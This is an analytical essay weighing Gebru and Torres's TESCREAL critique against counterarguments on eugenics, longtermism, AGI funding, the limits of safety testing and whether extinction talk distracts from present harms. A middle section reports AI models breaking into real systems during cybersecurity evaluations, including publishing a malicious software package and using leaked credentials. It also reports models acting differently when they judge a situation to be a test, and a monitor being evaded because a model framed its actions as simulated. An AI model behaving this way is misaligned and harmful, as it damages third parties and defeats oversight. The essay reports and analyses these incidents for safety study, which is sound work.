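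The case rests largely on published books, public conferences and recorded investments, so "conspiracy" is the wrong word for it. Hughes and Sennesh have a stronger objection when they point to transhumanism's progressive wing. The socialist novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a society called the Culture, in which benevolent AIs govern, people modify their bodies freely, and racial and gender hierarchies have disappeared. Torres describes the core of the bundle as "a libertarian version of transhumanism", which seems to exclude a socialist who hopes for Banks's future. But Torres also says that the term refers to people who want to create posthumanity, which seems to include that socialist. If the bundle does include such socialists, then right-wing politics and racial prejudice are common among some transhumanists but are not part of transhumanism itself.

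### Whether ancestry counts against a view

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because the evidence supports it.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Against TESCREALISM*, accuses Torres of this fallacy. He says Torres treats eugenics like a virus that infects each movement on contact, as if having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather made someone a eugenicist. He adds that the political philosopher John Rawls supported eugenics, and that this is no reason to discount all of Rawls's ideas.

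The genetic fallacy objection works against anyone who argues that longtermism must be false because Julian Huxley was a eugenicist. But origins can matter when old attitudes still affect people's decisions. On its page about the paper, DAIR says that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI" and result in harmful systems. The objection doesn't apply to this claim, because it is about the present.

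Gebru and Torres therefore need present-day evidence for both parts of their claim. Their examples do not show how common eugenic attitudes are, and showing that these attitudes lead to harmful systems is harder still. A language model can learn prejudice from text on the internet whatever its makers believe about heredity. To blame a eugenic inheritance, one would have to show that it changed a company's decisions, such as which groups to test a system on or which complaints to ignore. One way to find out would be to compare companies whose founders came from these circles with companies whose founders did not.

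Bentham's Bulldog also says that effective altruism goes back to MacAskill, Ord and the philosopher Peter Singer, and that none of them is a eugenicist. Torres points out that, before effective altruism existed, Ord wrote an article with Bostrom defending transhumanism and took a job at Bostrom's institute. Whether this connects Ord to eugenics depends on whether transhumanism is a form of eugenics.

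Torres says transhumanism is a form of eugenics, and an extreme one, because eugenicists wanted only to perfect the human species while transhumanists want to go beyond it. This compares their aims, but defenders of enhancement care more about means. Suppose a couple using IVF choose an embryo without the gene for a fatal childhood disease. No official compels them, and nobody loses the ability to have children. If eugenics was wrong because it was coercive, the couple's choice is nothing like California's forced sterilizations.

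Some disability scholars think coercion was only part of what was wrong with eugenics. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind and supported abortion rights, argued in 1999 that people who select against disability let a single trait stand for the whole child. She also argued that much of the disadvantage disabled people face comes from how society treats them. On this view, parents can choose freely and still repeat the eugenicists' judgement about whose lives are worth having. Their choice is also less free if they expect little help raising a disabled child.

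Defenders of selection reply that a woman who takes folic acid to prevent spina bifida does not insult people who have it. The comparison is imperfect because folic acid protects a child she already plans to have, while selection determines which child she has.

Coercion makes a large moral difference, and anyone who calls both practices "eugenics" without qualification hides it. But consent does not answer Asch's objection to ranking lives. How far her objection applies to transhumanists depends on what they want. A person can hope to live for 500 years without thinking less of anybody else, but those who worry that the wrong people are having children are ranking others, much as Galton did.

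*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the genealogical method to Gebru and Torres themselves. Its author traces their rhetoric to Catholic and royalist Anglican attacks on Calvinism, passed on by Romantic reactionaries and later by environmental and anti-globalisation activists, and gives this supposed tradition its own acronym, "R9PRESENTATIONALism". Some readers asked whether the post was satire, but the author defended the history in earnest and promised fuller citations.

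The post is a useful test of consistency. Even if its history were right, having theological ancestors would not make Gebru and Torres's criticisms of AGI less true, and the same reasoning applies to longtermism. But the evidence for the two histories differs. According to the post, Gebru and Torres may not know about the influence on them, whereas they can name transhumanists who knew and worked with the founders of later movements.

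### Whether fear of extinction depends on longtermism

Torres often attacks Bostrom's calculation that a tiny cut in extinction risk outweighs the lives of everyone now alive. Brennan argues that most people who worry about AI don't reason this way. These people expect very powerful AI well before 2100 and think it has a substantial chance of killing everyone, so the danger to people already alive is reason enough for them to worry.

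A calculation supports Brennan. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million lives in expectation. At an illustrative $5,000 per life, a health charity would need $400 billion to save that many. The calculation leaves out future people, including the 10^58 digital people whom Torres cites in describing longtermists' hopes.

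Those future people matter to the argument when the reduction in risk is minute. A project that lowers the risk by only one millionth of a percentage point saves 80 present lives in expectation, worth $400,000 at the same price per life. If 10^58 future people also count, it saves 10^50 lives. An advocate who can promise only a minute reduction therefore needs longtermism to justify a large budget. If the advocate can credibly promise a whole percentage point, present lives are enough to justify it, and the disagreement is about how likely AI is to kill everyone and how much anyone can do to prevent it.

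Brennan goes too far in concluding that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Pedersen and Moss found that respondents who endorsed longtermism tended to give AI risk a higher priority. The correlation does not show which belief came first, and some people may have become longtermists after starting to worry about AI. Respondents who favoured work on AI also gave more money to the survey's "longtermist" category, but that category's label included global catastrophic risks, so someone who feared an AI disaster within ten years might well have chosen it.

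Torres, for example, fears extinction but is not a longtermist. Religion News Service reports that Torres believes any attempt to build the TESCREAL utopia will end in human extinction. Torres counts humanity's replacement by posthumans as extinction, but many transhumanists would not.

The expected-lives argument answers part of Gebru and Torres's charge, since a person can work to prevent an AI catastrophe without accepting any of the seven ideologies. But the argument does not justify building AGI. Suppose governments banned AGI forever and humanity carried on much as it is. Nobody would die from AI, although people might miss medical advances that AGI could have brought. A longtermist who believes humanity's potential lies in trillions of posthuman lives could still call the ban an existential catastrophe. Gebru and Torres's criticism applies much better to that longtermist than to someone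 who only wants people to survive.

Brennan also denies that longtermists sacrifice the living in practice. Large effective altruist funders support both present and future people, and philosophers generally treat arguments that tiny odds can justify huge sacrifices as paradoxes to solve. Brennan also criticises Torres's alternative, quoting an article in which Torres wanted "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan answers that half of all children once died before 15, that 96 per cent now survive, and that many disabled people depend on technology to stay alive. This is a strong reply to that article, but it does not affect the joint paper, in which Gebru and Torres ask engineers to build tools for defined purposes.

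### Whether ideology still drives the race

Torres says the seven ideologies were responsible for "launching, sustaining, and accelerating" the race to build AGI. The evidence is strongest for the launch. Besides the early donations and investments, Religion News Service quotes Altman as saying that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman has also suggested that humans will be the first species "to design our own descendants", which sounds much like the posthuman hope Torres describes. Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company". Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined the company in 2025.

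Most of the money now comes from elsewhere. The Associated Press reported in "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (November 2026) that Anthropic's first public share offering came to about $81 billion, roughly 160 times the $500 million that Bankman-Fried's companies had invested in it. People can buy such shares for profit without knowing of the Extropians.

The size of the offering does not show that the founders have stopped believing in these ideologies. Investors can fund a goal that founders chose for other reasons, and early money can matter more than its size suggests if nobody else will invest. But commercial finance weakens the claim that the ideologies sustain the race. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, so an investor who cares only about profit has good reason to want it. AGI companies have also carried on even though Yudkowsky, who helped inspire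 OpenAI, now wants them all to stop.

Other critics of the companies explain the race in terms of power. Camille Sojit Pejcha, in Document Journal, describes TESCREAL as a tool that technology elites use to concentrate power. DAIR similarly says that those building AGI use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. A company that claims to be building the most important technology in history can ask for more money and more influence over regulation, whether or not its executives believe the claim.

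Belief and self-interest probably both motivate executives at these companies, and the two would lead them to act differently only when they conflict. If a company gave up large profits to bring about a posthuman future, or to prevent extinction, that would be good evidence of belief. If companies with no connection to these circles pursued AGI just as hard, that would suggest the race no longer depends on the people who started it. This matters to anyone who wants to stop the race, because changing the founders' minds would do little if their investors and competitors carried on without them.

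## Whether general AI can be tested for safety, and whether fear of extinction hides present harm

Whoever pays for the race to AGI, somebody has to decide whether the resulting systems are safe to use. Gebru and Torres argue that for a truly general system nobody can. They reason from two premises:

1. Engineers show that a system is safe by testing it on a defined task in a defined setting.
2. Its builders want AGI to do any task in any setting, so it has no defined task or setting.

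Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can show an AGI to be safe, however careful its makers are. They say the same of the chatbots that companies now sell as steps toward AGI, calling them "unscoped and thus unsafe" in a passage Jaiswal quotes. Gebru told a Stanford audience that trying to build AGI is "an inherently unsafe practice", according to The Stanford Daily.

The step from "untestable" to "unsafe" needs another premise, because a system that nobody has tested properly may still do no harm. It counts as unsafe only if its makers have the burden of proving it safe, as drug companies do before they can sell a new drug. Software companies mostly haven't had to meet that requirement. The conclusion will seem natural to readers who think they should, but not to those who think a product is acceptable until it hurts somebody.

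Gebru and Torres illustrate the problem with Galactica, a language model that Meta released in 2022. Meta advertised that it could summarise academic papers, solve maths problems "and more". Testers can check whether a program summarises papers accurately, but they can't check a claim as open-ended as "and more". As Globaia recounts, users soon got Galactica to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days.

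Ordinary tests of factual accuracy would probably have caught much of the nonsense, so the example may show only that Meta released a product too early.

Gebru and Torres advise engineers to build well-scoped systems instead of general AI, such as a program that detects one crop disease or translates one language. The disease detector could still fail, for instance on a plant variety it has never processed. But its makers can say which plants and farms they tested it on, so a farmer elsewhere can see that the results may not apply.

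### What a clean test result proves

Suppose testers ask a chatbot 3,000 questions and it makes no dangerous mistakes. If each answer independently has a probability p of being a dangerous mistake, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5 per cent when p is 0.001. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

They can say this only about questions like the ones they sampled. Suppose they asked everything in English, but 1 per cent of real questions are requests for medical advice in Amharic, and the chatbot gives dangerous answers to half of those. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5 per cent, five times the supposed limit, and the testers could not have learned this from their 3,000 clean trials. Testers of a program that translates Amharic weather reports could draw a fair sample of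 its uses. Nobody has a full list of uses to sample from for a machine that people may use for anything, and people keep thinking of new ones.

Rare disasters are even harder to test for. Testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in a million, and at that rate a product used a billion times a day would still fail 1,000 times a day.

### Testing for particular dangers

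Engineers rarely certify a general-purpose product for every use. Regulators approve a pacemaker without approving every possible use of the chip inside it, and a hospital could likewise test a chatbot for summarising patients' notes and approve it only for that. This is a good reply where somebody controls how people use the model, but it doesn't help much with a chatbot that millions of people open with no particular task in mind. It also concedes much of what Gebru and Torres say, because the hospital has to define the task before it can test the chatbot.

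AI companies and legislators have mostly tried testing for specific dangers instead. Testers ask whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and developers set thresholds of ability at which they must add safeguards. If skilled testers try everything they can and still can't get a model to design a virus, probably no one else can either, so the testers don't need to know who will use the model or why. This no longer holds once the model can do the dangerous thing, because safety then depends on whether it will and whether the safeguards hold, and both may vary with where and how the model is used.

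Illinois has written this approach into law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes an act, signed that month, that covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its definition of the underlying technology includes "generality of output", so it applies to the kind of system that Gebru and Torres call unscoped. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have helped to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The act does not require proof that a model is safe for everything.

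From 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for handling these risks and hire an independent auditor every year. Developers must also state each model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, which meets a small part of Gebru and Torres's call for systems with a defined scope.

The auditors, however, will check whether a company does what its framework and the act require, so a company could follow a poor test faithfully and still pass. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits are meant to confirm that companies comply with "their own standards".

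### Models that broke into real systems during tests

A safety test can itself do damage. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems during "capture-the-flag" exercises. These exercises required the models to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

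Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the first public account of three cases in which its models acted against real targets during testing. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same exercise, it usually carried on. The report also mentions OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

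Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. More generally, it calls building tests that represent how a model behaves in actual use "an open research problem".

This is roughly what one would expect from Gebru and Torres's argument. Anthropic had tested many situations, but not the dangerous one. Even the exercises lacked a defined scope, since no prompt specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. A program that only classifies leaves could not have published a software package, even if its testers had overlooked something.

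But testers could learn a good deal once they knew what to look for. Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation, and across 150 runs Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82 per cent of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 per cent and 33 per cent of runs, respectively. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, partly because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

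The same difficulty affects the 3,000-trial calculation. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the report's experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Testers could then ask the right questions and still get answers that real users would not. The experts call the broader problem an "evaluation gap". Benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk", according to a line quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

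Developers can also limit what a model can reach, which does not require them to predict its behaviour. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, and in later tests its new blocking monitors reliably caught the same behaviour. Another new monitor, which reviews records of a model's work afterwards, did worse, flagging only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because the model had described everything as a simulation in its written reasoning. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the figure rose to about 50 per cent.

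### Useful results and the dispute over AGI as a goal

According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres also argue that the pursuit of AGI is neither science nor engineering and diverts resources from useful research. The progress of general-purpose models makes that view hard to maintain. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the 2026 safety report found that AI systems were still improving fast in mathematics, science and software engineering, although a system that solves an advanced problem may fail at a simpler one.

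AI's progress in mathematics doesn't refute the argument that general AI can't be tested for safety. Proving a theorem is a well-scoped task, and a program can check every step of the proof, so mathematicians don't have to trust the model that wrote it. No such program exists for medical advice, and a model that is very good at mathematics can still do harm elsewhere, such as by breaking into a stranger's database.

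*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues against AGI as a goal without relying on the history of eugenics or the testing argument. It argues that because researchers disagree about what AGI is, the goal has caused controversy instead of uniting the field. The paper recommends many specific scientific, engineering and social goals or, if the field wants a single one, "supporting and benefiting human beings". That phrase is at least as vague as AGI. Defenders of the AGI goal can point to the progress in mathematics and science and say that companies have built useful systems while pursuing a vague goal.

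In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart name Gebru and Torres among critics who risk treating ideas about AGI as more uniform than they are. This bears on the premise that AGI has no defined task. OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, so a tester could list occupations and compare the machine with people who do them. That would show whether OpenAI had built what it wanted, but not whether the machine was safe. Pennachin and Goertzel define AGI as a program with "worries" and "feelings", which gives a tester much less to measure.

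### Present harms and the language of safety

Gebru and Torres think talk of safety itself does harm. According to Globaia, they argue that it first attracts resources for building AGI, then draws scrutiny towards a hypothetical apocalypse and away from the damage done in building it. They give several examples of this damage.

Time magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI's filters. The workers said the job left them "mentally scarred". In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru cited a later Wall Street Journal article about a worker who said he had lost his family because of five months of such work.

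LAION-5B is a set of 5 billion images that developers used to train image generators. It went offline in December 2023 after an investigation found child sexual abuse material in it. Gebru and Torres blame the ambition to build systems for everything, which they argue requires so much data that developers are less likely to check or even understand what they collect.

The chief technology officer of Lesan, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, said investors had walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the large models performed poorly in those languages. According to Inside Privacy, the 2026 safety report found that performance still declines in unfamiliar languages and cultural contexts. In remarks published by the AI Now Institute, Gebru praised Lesan alongside Ghana NLP and Te Hiku Media, a Māori group that refused to license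 its language data to an American company.

These are real harms, but fear of extinction plays little part in them. Lesan's investors had believed claims about how good the big companies' products were. LAION-5B's problems came from careless data collection. The Kenyan case best fits the charge that fear of extinction hides present harm, because people damaged their own health making a product safer for a company that promises to benefit all of humanity. But journalists found the story despite talk of extinction.

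Gebru and Torres also say that companies escape blame by describing AI systems as if they were people. When Anthropic described its break-ins, it attributed "recklessness" to Claude, which could draw attention away from the humans who left the internet connected, but it also stated plainly that somebody had misconfigured the exercise.

Some remarks by people who fear extinction fit the charge better. Asked about present harms such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Gebru says Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that her concerns about language models were minuscule compared with his. Both men openly ranked the dangers, but their remarks alone don't show that the ranking changed what anyone else did.

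*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from current harms into a chain of causes and questions each one. For example, it questions whether such talk increased hype and investment in the first place. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made more people fear extinction. More investment also need not stop anyone from dealing with current harms. But the paper grants that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could certainly distract from those harms.

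### Experiments on public concern

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether frightening stories change what people worry about. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the headlines shown to each group differed in content but not in tone.

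Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how they changed after the extinction headlines. The P values are adjusted for the number of tests, and a value below 0.05 is the usual standard for ruling out chance.

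| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

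In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact. This was the only rating that fell, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger third study, where participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

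The experiments measured answers given soon after one set of headlines, which may differ from the effect of years of news coverage. A person can also rate two dangers as very serious, but funders have limited money and parliaments have limited time to divide between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human-like, likewise accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

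Warnings about extinction are a poor way to get the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most power to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. A company that wanted to distract voters from present harm could choose a better subject, though it might be trying to distract legislators instead.

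### Money, lobbying and law

There is much less evidence about institutions. Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers provides some, since only about 3 per cent of the papers were on AI safety. A topic that small can't have crowded out much of the field's other published research. Their count does not cover grants. Effective altruist funders do favour existential risk, but that doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to research on bias or the pay of data workers.

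Governments have discussed extinction at the highest level, but some official bodies have also paid attention to present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a Nature editorial that called for less talk of doomsday, notes that the subject had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The 2026 safety report also covers harms that AI is already causing, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

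The Illinois act gives Gebru and Torres better support. Its audits concern catastrophic risk, so a company could pass one while underpaying its data workers or selling a chatbot that gives bad answers in Amharic. OpenAI endorsed the bill and called it one of the strongest of its kind, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The endorsement also carried little financial risk, since the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which the audit rule begins to apply. Gebru had noticed similar behaviour in 2023, when OpenAI asked the US Congress for regulation but, by her account, responded to the EU's move to regulate by saying it might have to leave the European Union.

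Two episodes are not enough to prove a strategy. A company that sincerely feared catastrophe would have endorsed the Illinois bill too. Records of how the same companies lobbied on bills about training data, labour and discrimination would be better evidence, especially if the companies fought those bills while supporting ones about catastrophe.

Gebru herself proposes bills of that kind. She wants existing agencies to regulate AI companies as ordinary corporations, make them disclose their training data, require people's consent before companies use their work, and make it harder to exploit labour. Legislators could adopt these measures without deciding whether AI might kill everyone, and could keep the audits as well.
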